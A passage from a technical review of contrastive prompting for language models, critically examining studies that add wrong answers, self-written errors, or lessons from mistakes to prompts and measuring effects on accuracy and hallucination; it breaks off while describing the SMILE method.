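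The ratings are good evidence that models can work out what went wrong. But the two kinds of pairs led to equally good explanations, so the ratings don't explain why unexplained pairs produced better answers. All seven models were more accurate with unexplained pairs on the same task, labeling GSM8K answers.

The researchers measured the overlap in two-word sequences between the models' explanations and those in the prompt. It was 0.152 with explained pairs and 0.093 with unexplained pairs, where the model had seen no explanations to copy. The models' explanations were also longer with explained pairs, averaging 373 characters against 237. The models had clearly imitated the style of the examples, but this does not show that the imitation made them less accurate. A more direct test would vary the style of the explanations and check whether accuracy recovered.

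The explanations may also have been faulty. In the donut example, the explanation places the error in line 2 of the wrong answer, where the secretary takes four donuts, but the mistake is in line 3, where the coworkers steal 25. The explanation also omits a second error, since taking 2, 4 and 25 from 50 leaves 19, not 23. If GPT-4's other explanations have similar flaws, the experiment shows the harm from flawed explanations as much as the harm from adding explanations at all.

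Showing a model real mistakes does not always help, even when they are paired with the right answers. In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) showed a model its own wrong predictions together with the corrections. They found that this confused the model about the task instead of refining its predictions.

### Putting the lesson into words

Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that explicit principles are "the key ingredient" in learning from wrong examples. Their method, LEAP, turns a model's mistakes into general advice:

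1. The model answers each of a few example questions 15 times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. There are six examples for HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several facts, and three for each of the other sets.
2. A program keeps the answers that are wrong.
3. The model receives each wrong answer with the correct one, explains the error and writes a lesson for future questions. Zhang and colleagues call these lessons low-level principles.
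4. In one version of the method, the model condenses the lessons into about five high-level principles that do not refer to particular examples.
5. The final prompt contains the principles, the original correct examples and the new question.

The final prompt does not include the wrong answers, so it is not strictly contrastive. One principle from HotpotQA is to look beyond the most obvious feature when asked what two things have in common. Another, from the reading dataset DROP, is to round numbers only at the end of a calculation.

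HotpotQA is the more relevant test of factual recall because the model received no reference texts and had to rely on what it had learned in training. In DROP, the model reads a passage and often has to count or calculate from it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Set and prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4-turbo | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correct examples only | 29.10 | 36.35 | 38.10 | 28.25 |
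| HotpotQA, low-level principles added | 32.60 | 39.30 | 37.85 | 23.70 |
| HotpotQA, high-level principles added | 30.35 | 39.65 | 38.75 | 25.50 |
| DROP, correct examples only | 63.20 | 72.05 | 83.40 | 64.60 |
| DROP, low-level principles added | 63.35 | 79.55 | 83.60 | 67.15 |
| DROP, high-level principles added | 63.00 | 78.60 | 80.00 | 67.60 |

On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 each gained at most a little over three points, while Gemini Pro lost 4.6 points with low-level principles. Averaged over the four models, low-level principles added 0.4 points and high-level principles added 0.6. The largest gain in the table was 7.5 points, for GPT-4 on DROP, where the prompt already contained the facts.

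Mathematics scores mostly changed by about a percentage point or less. GPT-4 rose from 93.6% to 94.2% on GSM8K with low-level principles, while Claude 2 fell from 84.3% to 82.7%. Llama 2 70B also scored lower with principles, even when GPT-4 had written them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the method requires a model that follows instructions well.

Di and colleagues similarly expect prompts with wrong examples to help weaker models less. The results from Alazraki and colleagues do not fully match this expectation, because Titan, the weakest of their seven models, improved on all four sets when solving problems.

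Zhang and colleagues also report results on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. In 37 of 42 combinations of task and model, at least one kind of principle beat the ordinary prompt. This count favors LEAP because it had two chances to win in each combination. Both kinds won in 24. The ordinary prompt was also shorter than the LEAP prompts and had no extra correct examples to match their length.

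Zhang and colleagues base their case for explicit principles partly on an attempt to reproduce the gains from scrambled reasoning. When they used better code to extract the model's final answer, GSM8K scores changed by more than ten points, and scrambled reasoning did about as well as ordinary chain of thought or worse. This casts further doubt on using scrambled reasoning as incorrect examples, but it is not evidence against using real mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their principles with unexplained pairs, and Alazraki and colleagues did not test general principles.

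Zhang and colleagues attribute Gemini Pro's losses on HotpotQA to principles that were correct but wordy, repetitive and too focused on the examples they came from. Alazraki and colleagues criticize explanations for nearly the same reasons. A comment on one donut problem and a short rule for many problems are both "explicit" lessons, but there is no reason to expect them to work equally well.

*FLEx* (2026) also favors short, general lessons. It groups a model's errors to find typical ones, then condenses verified human-written explanations of them into a summary. It puts this summary, without the individual mistakes, before every new question.

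### Correcting a method and correcting a fact

Alazraki and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a lesson from one problem often applies to the next. The donut example teaches the model to take half of what remains, not half of the original number. Calculating from what remains also solves another problem in the same prompt, which asks how much of a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle is left after Luke completes 10% of it, then 20% of the remainder, then 30% of what remains after that. The question contains all the necessary numbers, and the model can check its answer by recalculating.

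A corrected fact may not help with the next question. Correcting the opening year of the Eiffel Tower from 1887 to 1889 gives the model no information about when the Brooklyn Bridge opened. As with the capital cities, the example could still reveal a pattern, in this case confusing the start of construction with the opening, because work on the tower began in 1887. But this would help only a model that had already learned when the bridge opened.

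The mathematics experiments can therefore show that a model uses the difference between a right and a wrong answer, and whether an explanation helps it do so, but not that the same prompt would make a model invent fewer dates, names or sources. The tasks also gave the models little reason to abstain, so the experiments did not test whether wrong examples make a model more likely to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

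HotpotQA lies between the two cases, because a model has to both recall facts and combine them correctly. Advice about comparing two things can help a model combine facts, but it cannot supply a missing one. Even with the best principles, GPT-4 answered only about 40% of the questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues did not count abstentions separately, so the three-point gain in accuracy may not mean that GPT-4 gave fewer false answers.

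A warning about a particular false claim is most likely to help when the model faces the same question again. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a failed attempt at a question in the prompt and then asked the same question. Accuracy still fell sharply on most test sets when they labeled the attempt as wrong, but MMLU, which depends more on knowledge than on reasoning, was an exception. One possible reason is that MMLU questions are multiple choice, so ruling out one of four options helps even a model that does not know the answer. Ruling out an answer to a different question would not narrow the options.

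## Asking the model to write the wrong answer itself

Someone who needs to ask a question usually can't warn the model about wrong answers to it. In *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners*, Yao (2024) had the model write both a correct and an incorrect answer itself and decide which one was correct. Yao called this contrastive prompting, but it is zero-shot, meaning the prompt contains no demonstrations.

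### The two steps

1. The prompt consists of the question followed by "Let's give a correct and a wrong answer." The model continues the text, usually with some reasoning for each answer.
2. A second prompt contains everything so far plus a phrase such as "Therefore, the correct answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and a program reads off the final answer.

In one problem, Roger has 14 books to put away, a librarian takes 2 of them, and 3 books fit on a shelf. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote that Roger needs 12 / 3 = 4 shelves under "Correct answer" and 12 / 3 = 3 under "Wrong answer". In the second step it gave 4. In every output Yao printed, the second step repeats the answer the model has already labeled correct, so it is not an independent check.

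### Where it gained and where it lost

Yao tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo on twelve sets of questions. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, on ten of them. This version of AQuA includes the multiple-choice options.

| Questions | Plain prompt | "Let's think step by step." | Correct and wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 35.9 | 90.9 | 88.8 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 41.3 | 70.1 | 62.2 |
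| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 86.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 92.4 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 82.9 | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| StrategyQA | 64.8 | 69.8 | 73.4 |
| Working out dates | 73.2 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Tracking swaps | 40.7 | 93.1 | 44.4 |
| Joining last letters | 5.0 | 90.2 | 23.4 |
| Tracking coin flips | 36.6 | 98.6 | 33.2 |

The 53-point gain on GSM8K was measured against a very weak baseline, a plain prompt that made the model state a number before it could write any reasoning. The contrastive prompt let the model work through the problem first. "Let's think step by step" does the same without mentioning errors, and it scored slightly higher.

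The commonsense results are more relevant to hallucination. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-4 gained only 0.6 points over the plain prompt. On StrategyQA, it gained 8.6 points over the plain prompt and 3.6 over step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained between two and three points over the plain prompt on each set.

With the contrastive prompt, GPT-4 lost accuracy on AddSub, dates and coin flips. The coin questions describe who flips a coin and ask whether it is still heads up, so guessing would get about half of them right. GPT-4 got only a third right. Since the answer is always yes or no, the answer it gave as wrong was presumably correct in most cases.

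### Does the model know its likely errors?

Yao attributes the gains to the model's "self-awareness" of its potential errors. A useful control for this claim is the prompt "Let's give a correct answer.", which allows reasoning but doesn't mention wrong answers. Yao also varied the order of the two answers on some sets. These are GPT-4's scores:

| Prompt | GSM8K | AQuA | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA |
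|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35.9 | 41.3 | 64.8 | 82.9 |
| Correct answer only | 75.9 | 71.7 | 71.8 | 82.3 |
| Correct and wrong answer | 88.8 | 62.2 | 73.4 | 83.5 |
| Correct answer first, then wrong | 89.7 | 58.7 | – | – |
| Wrong answer first, then correct | 86.1 | 69.3 | – | – |

On StrategyQA, asking for only a correct answer produced 7.0 points of the 8.6-point gain. If Yao used the full set of 2,290 questions, the remaining 1.6 points are within the margin of error of about 2.6. Asking for a wrong answer as well added 12.9 points on GSM8K, far too many to be luck, but lowered the score on AQuA by 9.5 points.

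The order of the answers is also hard to reconcile with Yao's explanation. A model writes from left to right, and in Yao's printed examples the correct answer comes first, so the wrong answer can't influence it. If wrong answers worked as warnings, the model should do best when it writes them first, but on GSM8K this order scored 3.6 points lower than the reverse. On AQuA it scored higher than the reverse, but still lower than the prompt that asked only for a correct answer.

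Yao replies that the model engages in "contrastive thinking" before it writes either answer. The instruction could change the probability of the first answer. Yao shows that on one StrategyQA question, GPT-4 gave the right answer a higher probability with the contrastive prompt than with either of two others. One question is not enough to establish a general effect, and a higher probability doesn't show that the model had identified a particular mistake.

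Better evidence would be that the model's "wrong" answers match the mistakes it makes under a plain prompt. Yao gives one example, a problem about bottle caps. The contrastive prompt produced 4 as the correct answer and −4 as the wrong one. Yao says GPT-4 also answered −4 under the plain prompt, but the plain-prompt output printed in the paper is 4, which is correct.

Yao also sorted 240 of GPT-4's replies by hand, ten successes and ten failures from each set. In 112 of the 120 successes, the "wrong" answer really was wrong. This test is easy to pass, because almost any made-up number is wrong, even one from a mistake GPT-4 is unlikely to make, such as 12 / 3 = 3. In the 120 failures, both answers were wrong 91 times, and the model labeled the correct answer "wrong" 23 times. The other six contained no wrong answer.

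Simply writing more text before answering may also help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another set of factual questions. A single copy of the sentence helped less. Earlier researchers found no benefit from filler in older models, so the extra text is a better explanation for gains on current models than for Yao's results.

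### A fact the model knows and one it does not

Whether these methods can reduce hallucination depends on why the model is wrong. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Mistral 7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean under one prompt but named the Pacific when another prompt asked for truthful answers.

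Suppose that such a model gives the Indian Ocean a probability of 40%, the Pacific 55%, and other answers 5%. If it first writes "Wrong answer: Pacific Ocean" and doesn't repeat that name, the probability of the Indian Ocean rises to

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 0.89.

If the model writes "Wrong answer: Indian Ocean" instead, it has ruled out the right answer. A model that rejects the Pacific in 80% of its replies and the Indian Ocean in the rest would be right about 0.80 × 0.89 ≈ 71% of the time, up from 40%. But if it rejected the Pacific in only 40% of its replies, it would be right about 36% of the time, slightly less often than before. The method works only if the model is better at recognizing a wrong answer than at avoiding it. If the model writes the correct answer first, it can't use the wrong answer to narrow the choices, so any benefit has to come from the instruction.

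Now suppose that a model has no idea when the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan was born, and considers twenty years equally likely. Its chance of guessing correctly is 1/20. If it first rejects one year at random, the true year survives with probability 19/20, and the model then picks it with probability 1/19. The overall chance is

19/20 × 1/19 = 1/20,

exactly what it was before. The reply might read "Correct answer: 1980. Wrong answer: 1990", which contains an invented date and makes it look as if the model had considered an alternative and ruled it out. The prompt also asks for a correct answer, which discourages the model from abstaining.

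In one of Yao's failure cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered that a pear would sink in water and explained that pears are denser than water. Under "Wrong answer" it wrote that pears are known for their ability to float, which is true. The model gave a fluent reason for each answer, so a reader could not tell from the reasons which one to believe.

Simhi and colleagues measured how often a prompt corrects a model's errors when it knows the answer and when it doesn't. They used a simple instruction to be factual and precise, not a contrastive prompt. They asked three small models each question six times and counted an answer as known if the model got it right every time and unknown if it never did. They then collected errors on known answers by changing the prompt, for example by adding typos or false statements. The instruction corrected 9% to 51% of these errors, depending on the model and the setting,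 but only about 1% to 3% of the errors on unknown answers.

Many errors of current models are correctable. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of them, which the researchers checked by having each model complete the original passage. Without reasoning, however, the models could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of the facts. With reasoning, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. A contrastive prompt could in principle help them recall some of the rest, though models have probably stored a smaller share of the facts about subjects without a Wikipedia page.

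Having a model write false statements may also make its final answer less accurate. Gekhman and colleagues checked the factual statements in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. On the corrected SimpleQA, its final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all of these statements were true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions explain part of this difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared replies to the same question. A false statement may do less harm when it is labeled "wrong" than when the model treats it as true, but a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can't label it reliably.

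Self-written wrong answers may be more useful for detecting that a model doesn't know something than for helping it answer correctly. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had models write alternatives to their own answers and rate their confidence in each one separately. A model that knows nothing about Kang might be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and also 60% confident that he was born in 1990. The method corrects this by dividing the confidence in the main answer by the total confidence across all the answers, including the main one, if that total exceeds 100%. With ten different years at 60% each, the total is 600%, so the confidence in each year falls to 10%.

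The full method also discounts overlapping alternatives and accounts for how often the model repeats its answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller than with the best competing method by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.092 on SimpleQA. A user could discard low-confidence answers, which would turn some false answers into abstentions.

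### Turning the errors into instructions

Errors a model writes itself can also improve the prompt for later questions. In *CAP-CoT*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give one model three roles. As the solver, it answers a question. As the challenger, it writes a plausible solution with a deliberate flaw, such as a skipped step or a confusion between two concepts. In the third role, it compares the two solutions and adds general advice to the solver's instructions. For instance, if it finds that the solver kept an invalid solution after squaring an equation, it adds a rule for every step that can introduce false solutions.

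After two or three rounds, the solver works alone with the improved instructions. Chen and colleagues report higher accuracy on six sets of questions with four models. The same model writes the solutions, the flaws and the feedback, so the process adds no facts the model lacks.

### The model's first attempts as negative examples

The methods of Yao and Chen and colleagues rely on the model to determine what is right. *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning* (Gao and Das, 2024) uses human votes instead. It takes questions from a cooking forum on StackExchange and a general forum on Reddit, and uses the reply with the most votes as the good example. The bad example is either the lowest-rated human reply or the model's own first attempt, written without any examples. The second option needs no stored collection of past mistakes.

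The labels were "preferred answer" and "less preferred answer", or similar wording. Gao and Das compared three ways of using a pair:

- With examples only, the prompt contains the labeled pair and the new question.
- With instruction only, the model first analyzes what distinguishes the two answers, and the final prompt contains this analysis without the pair.
- With both, the final prompt contains the pair and the analysis.

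The control prompt had two top-rated answers, the same number of answers as one contrastive pair. GPT-4 scored the replies. The table gives ChatGPT's results with human negatives before the slash and with self-generated negatives after it.

| Prompt | StackExchange | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Two top-rated answers | 0.570 | 0.583 |
| Examples only | 0.592 / 0.589 | 0.654 / 0.659 |
| Instruction only | 0.598 / 0.597 | 0.640 / 0.642 |
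| Both | 0.601 / 0.603 | 0.690 / 0.701 |

Self-generated negatives did about as well as human ones, and slightly better on Reddit. Gao and Das suggest that people often vote replies down for being rude, which ChatGPT rarely is. Its own first attempts show its typical faults, such as a lack of emotion and detail. Using both the pair and the analysis usually worked best, though with GPT-4 on Reddit the three contrastive prompts were nearly tied.

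GPT-4's prompt for judging the replies also included good and bad answers, so it may have scored a reply higher for differing from the bad examples, whether or not people would have liked it more. But its scores correlated moderately well with human ratings, at 0.65 on StackExchange and 0.58 on Reddit.

These results don't measure whether the model's answers are true. Gao and Das chose to focus on tasks where preferences matter, "rather than tasks with objective right or wrong answers", and they note that a negative example need not be incorrect. Their one task with a strict criterion for success was to write a sentence containing five given words, which doesn't test whether the sentence is true. GPT-4 succeeded 90.0% of the time with two good examples and 94.3% with a contrastive pair and analysis.

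The study therefore shows that contrastive examples can control style. Improving style could even make replies less truthful. If the preferred replies on a cooking forum include personal stories, a model that imitates them has to invent experiences it never had. Gao and Das did not check for such fabrications.

Later work on style suggests that it matters whose mistakes the prompt contains. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models imitate individual writers, then added the failed imitations to the prompt with the model's explanations of what was wrong with them. GPT-4o judged whether a new imitation or the writer's real text was closer in style to other samples of the writer's work. Claude 3 Sonnet's imitations won 54.5% of these comparisons with the full method, 46.0% without the explanations, and 43.5%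 with neither explanations nor failed imitations. Most of the gain came from the explanations, whereas in mathematics unexplained errors had worked better.

When Claude 3 Sonnet used the prompt built from GPT-4o's attempts, its win rate fell to 42.5%. GPT-4o's win rate fell from 31.0% to 18.3% with Claude's prompt. Swapping only the explanations made almost no difference, so a model seems to learn more from its own failures than from another model's. Alazraki and colleagues took their wrong answers from older, weaker models, so they may have underestimated how much a model can learn from its own errors. However, the swap results concern writing style and may not hold for mathematics.

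## Retrieving correct and incorrect answers to similar questions

A fixed set of demonstrations may have little to do with the user's question. A search program can instead pick new examples for each question, such as one about digestion for a question about digestion. Li, Stenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried this with correct and incorrect answers. They scored how many of the statements in the model's replies were true, which makes their experiment more relevant to hallucination than the studies of mathematics. The contrastive prompt scored best, but correct examples alone may account for most of its advantage.

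### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The experiment adapts retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up texts and adds them to the prompt to help the model answer. The standard system of Li and colleagues has five steps:

1. A program splits 999 Wikipedia articles on major topics into chunks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. A small language model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, its embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
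3. The small model also computes an embedding of the user's question. The program multiplies it with the embedding of each chunk, number by number, and adds up the products. A larger sum means a closer match.
4. The program puts the two best-matching chunks in the prompt, followed by the question.
5. The main language model writes an answer.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. A question with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 against a chunk at (0.6, 0.8), and 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28 against a chunk at (0.8, −0.6). The program would choose the first chunk.

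Retrieval can supply a fact that the model never learned, such as a birthday. But *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can still hallucinate if the search finds nothing relevant or the model misinterprets the retrieved text.

### Replacing Wikipedia with answered questions

The contrastive version searches a collection of questions with known answers instead of Wikipedia. Li and colleagues used all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which come with lists of correct and incorrect answers, and the first 32 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU (1,824 questions). For MMLU, they treated the right option as the correct answer and the other options as incorrect answers. The model had to write out its answer instead of picking a letter.

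For each question, the program found the most similar other question in the same dataset and added its answers to the prompt. The paper's appendix gives the template, which starts with an instruction to answer truthfully and concisely. Filled in with two TruthfulQA questions, the rest looks like this:

```
Considering these examples:
Question: What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?
Correct Answer: The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system.
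Question: What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?
Incorrect Answer: You grow watermelons in your stomach.
Question: Can people who have been consumed by a wolf be rescued?
Correct Answer:
```

The positive-only version leaves out the incorrect answer and the repeated question above it. Li and colleagues also tested both versions with two retrieved questions instead of one.

The standard prompt has Wikipedia text in place of these examples and ends with "Answer:" instead of "Correct Answer:". The contrastive prompt therefore differs in the source and format of its retrieved text and in its final label, as well as in including a wrong answer. All the contrastive runs used Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model with about 7 billion weights.

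### Scoring each claim

FActScore measures factuality by splitting a reply into separate claims and giving the percentage that a judge finds supported. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) illustrates this kind of split with a sentence saying that Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona, Spain, in 1879. The sentence makes three claims: that he was born in Spain, in Barcelona, and in 1879. Einstein was born in Ulm, Germany, in 1879, so only the third claim is true and the score is 33.3, whereas a test that marks whole answers right or wrong would give the sentence no credit.

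These are the FActScore results for the contrastive prompt and some of the alternatives:

| What the prompt contained | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing retrieved | 52.75 | 64.58 |
| Wikipedia passages (standard) | 53.85 | 63.73 |
| Wikipedia passages, search widened with extra keywords | 55.82 | 63.75 |
| Only the most relevant Wikipedia sentences | 54.45 | 65.87 |
| One correct and one incorrect answer | 57.00 | 74.44 |

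The contrastive prompt beat the standard one by 10.7 points on MMLU and 3.2 on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, it led the widened Wikipedia search by only 1.2 points. The standard prompt was also a weak baseline on MMLU. Li and colleagues write that the model without retrieval consistently did worse, but on MMLU it scored 0.85 points higher than the model with Wikipedia passages.

The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. If every reply counted as either entirely true or entirely false, and the scores under the two prompts were independent, the margin for the gain would be about 4.8 points on TruthfulQA and 3.0 on MMLU. Partly true replies would narrow these margins, and testing both prompts on the same questions usually would too. Chance could therefore explain the TruthfulQA gain, but probably not the MMLU gain.

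FActScore comes closer to measuring hallucination than accuracy does, because every unsupported claim lowers it. But it is the percentage of a reply's claims that are supported, so a reply with more false claims can score higher. A reply with six true claims and four false ones scores 60, while a reply with one of each scores 50. Li and colleagues do not report how many claims the replies contained or how often the model declined to answer. They used GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge, an older model that may mark as true some of the misconceptions TruthfulQA was built to test.

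A true reply can also be incomplete. One MMLU question asks which of three vibrations of a carbon dioxide molecule absorb infrared light. The correct answer is bending and asymmetric stretching. The model named only bending when given Wikipedia passages, but named both with the contrastive prompt. The second reply is better, but the first made no false claim, so this improvement is not a reduction in hallucination.

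### How much the wrong answers added

The paper reports no factuality results for prompts with only correct examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the incorrect answers. It does report ROUGE-L scores for such prompts, which measure a reply's word overlap with a reference answer.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If this series has c words, the reply has m and the reference has n, the score is

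100 × 2c / (m + n).

For another MMLU question, about when the production period in the history of marketing ended, the reference answer is "In the 1920s". If a model outputs "In the 1950s", two of the three words match, so the score is 100 × 4/6 ≈ 67. The correct answer "The production period in the history of marketing ended in the 1920s" contains all three reference words, but it scores lower than the false one, at 100 × 6/15 = 40, because it is twelve words long.

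| What the prompt contained | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 23.86 | 8.91 |
| One correct answer | 26.14 | 18.96 |
| Two correct answers | 25.68 | 22.02 |
| One correct and one incorrect answer | 27.79 | 23.87 |
| Two correct and two incorrect answers | 27.51 | 24.90 |

On MMLU, replacing the Wikipedia passages with one correct answer raised ROUGE-L by 10.1 points, and adding an incorrect answer raised it by another 4.9. On TruthfulQA, the same two steps added 2.3 and 1.7 points. The correct answer alone therefore accounted for 67% of the total gain on MMLU and 58% on TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues cite the full 3.93-point gain on TruthfulQA as evidence for contrastive examples, although it includes the gain from the correct answer alone.

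The prompt with two correct answers is a better control, since it is about as long as the contrastive prompt, which has one correct and one incorrect answer. The contrastive prompt scores 2.1 points higher than this control on TruthfulQA and 1.9 points higher on MMLU. The control isn't perfect, because its second example comes from a less similar question.

Li and colleagues also compared the embeddings of the replies with those of the reference answers, and the contrastive prompt scored higher than the control by 2.9 points on TruthfulQA and 4.0 on MMLU. This comparison depends less on exact wording than ROUGE-L does, but a false reply on the right topic can still be similar to the reference. The wrong answers in the prompt seemed to bring the replies closer to the references, though not necessarily by making them more truthful.

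If the gain in FActScore split in the same proportions as the gain in ROUGE-L, the wrong answers would account for about 3.5 of the 10.7 points gained on MMLU and 1.3 of the 3.2 on TruthfulQA. This is a rough guess, because much of the ROUGE-L gain probably reflects the form of the replies. MMLU's reference answers are often a few words long, while the model without examples tended to write full sentences. In the carbon dioxide example, the model without retrieval repeated most of the question and stopped before giving an answer. A single short example can correct this habit without teaching the model any facts. Wang and colleagues similarly found that demonstrations mainly showed a model what an answer should look like.

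### When the examples come from the test

Li and colleagues took their examples from the test questions and hid only the question the model was answering. The search program could retrieve the answer to every other test question.

Suppose TruthfulQA contained both the wolf question and a second version of it, "Is it possible to save someone a wolf has eaten?" When the model had to answer the first version, the second would still be in the collection with its correct answer. A program that picked an example at random would have a 1 in 816 chance of finding it, but one that looked for the most similar question would almost certainly find it, and the model could copy the answer.

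It is possible to estimate how many such near-duplicates would explain the results. Let d be the share of test questions that have one, and s the FActScore under the standard prompt. If the model scored 100 on these questions and s on the others, the gain would be d × (100 − s). The 3.15-point gain on TruthfulQA would require

d = 3.15 / (100 − 53.85) ≈ 6.8%,

or about 56 of the 817 questions. On MMLU, d would have to be about 30%, or roughly 540 of 1,824. A few dozen near-duplicates are plausible in a set of questions about common misconceptions, but 540 are much less so. Copying could therefore explain the whole gain on TruthfulQA, but probably not on MMLU.

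Less similar questions can also reveal something about the test. The watermelon example shows that the popular belief is the wrong answer. This hint is useful for almost all of TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that elicit such beliefs. It would be less useful for ordinary questions, where the popular belief is often right. In MMLU, an example from the same exam can show that answers take a form such as "I and III only".

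A stricter test would draw the examples from a separate set of questions, as Alazraki and colleagues did. It would also remove any examples that nearly repeat a test question and report whether the gain depends on how similar the remaining ones are. In practice, overlap can be acceptable. A company's support staff answer many of the same questions every week, and looking up a verified answer is a sensible way to avoid inventing one. But in that case the model may need only the correct answer, without an incorrect one for contrast.

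### Comparing passages instead of answers

Most users have no collection of questions with labeled right and wrong answers, so some researchers keep the retrieved passages and have the model compare them before it answers. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) found that a misleading passage can outweigh several supporting ones. Comparing the passages could help with this common weakness of retrieval.

Ranaldi, Valentino and Freitas (*Eliciting Critical Reasoning in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Contrastive Explanations*, 2025) had language models write explanations that contrast how relevant the retrieved passages are, then used these explanations as demonstrations to instruct smaller models. They report that the method outperformed leading retrieval systems with far fewer prompts and demonstrations, and was robust to changes in the retrieved documents.

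Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations*, extended the idea to passages in several languages. Their prompt contains five Wikipedia passages and tells the model to:

1. identify the main points in the passages;
2. discuss whether each passage is relevant, quoting the parts that matter;
3. weigh the passages against each other in a single neutral argument;
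4. give a short final answer.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three sets of questions in multiple languages.

| Model | No passages | Passages only | Passages compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 31.2 | 46.9 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.6 | 53.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 40.4 | 55.3 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 57.4 | 64.8 |

The two larger models gained more than seven points from the comparison, while the two smaller ones lost accuracy. One likely reason is that small models have trouble with long instructions. GPT-4o followed all the steps 90.5% of the time, and Llama 3 1B only 40.0%.

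The gains may come from reasoning in general rather than from contrast, because the passages-only prompt called for an answer without any reasoning. Leaving out the discussion of each passage lowered the larger models' results by 5.2% on average, and leaving out the weighing step lowered them by 6.5%. Both steps contribute, but testing a prompt for ordinary step-by-step reasoning about the same passages would show whether the gains depend on comparing them.

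The same study tested the prompt on disputed territories, where sources in different languages often disagree. When asked in English which country controls a territory, GPT-4o gave the expected answer 85% of the time with only the passages and 100% when it compared them. All the English percentages are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 questions, so the difference is probably three answers.

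A prompt can also contrast two questions. In *RaCoT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a stronger model writes a question that resembles the user's but has a different answer, and describes how the two questions differ. If the user asks who wrote *Solaris*, for example, the other question might be who directed the film. The main model uses the description to look for the novelist and ignore the director, both when it searches and when it answers.

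With Llama 3 8B, the full method answered 59.9% of questions correctly on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, and 73.8% on TriviaQA. Without the contrast, accuracy fell by 4.8 and 4.2 points. Here a small model did benefit from the contrast, perhaps because a stronger model had already worked out the difference. Cai and colleagues also planted misleading passages among the search results. At most 24% of the method's answers relied on them, compared with up to 57% for competing methods. This result is more direct evidence about hallucination than the accuracy gains, although the prompt contains no wrong answers.

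*CounterRefine* (2026) applies a similar idea to the model's own draft. The model answers from web search results, and the system then searches again using that answer, looking for evidence that could confirm or correct it. Compared with a single search, this raised the share of correct answers on SimpleQA by 4.0 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.8 with GPT-5. With 4,326 questions, both gains are too large to attribute to chance. But the second search can also supply a missing fact, so these gains do not show that the contrast itself helped.

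## Choosing examples from the model's own past mistakes

The wrong answers in a data set are the ones its creators expected, and a given model may make different mistakes. Researchers can find that model's mistakes by testing it on questions with known answers. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *The Value of Being Wrong*, did this with models that answer questions about images. Their method, SMILE, raised accuracy, but it uses the mistakes only to select examples and never puts them in the prompt. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *C-ICL*, put a model's mistakes in the prompt and counted how many names the model made up.

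### How SMILE selects examples

Unlike the wrong answers that Yao had a model write on the spot, SMILE's come from earlier questions with known answers. The method has five steps:

1. The model answers every question in a labeled collection three times. If its most common answer is wrong, a program stores the image, the question, the right answer and the mistake.
2. When a new question arrives, the model makes a first guess without any examples.
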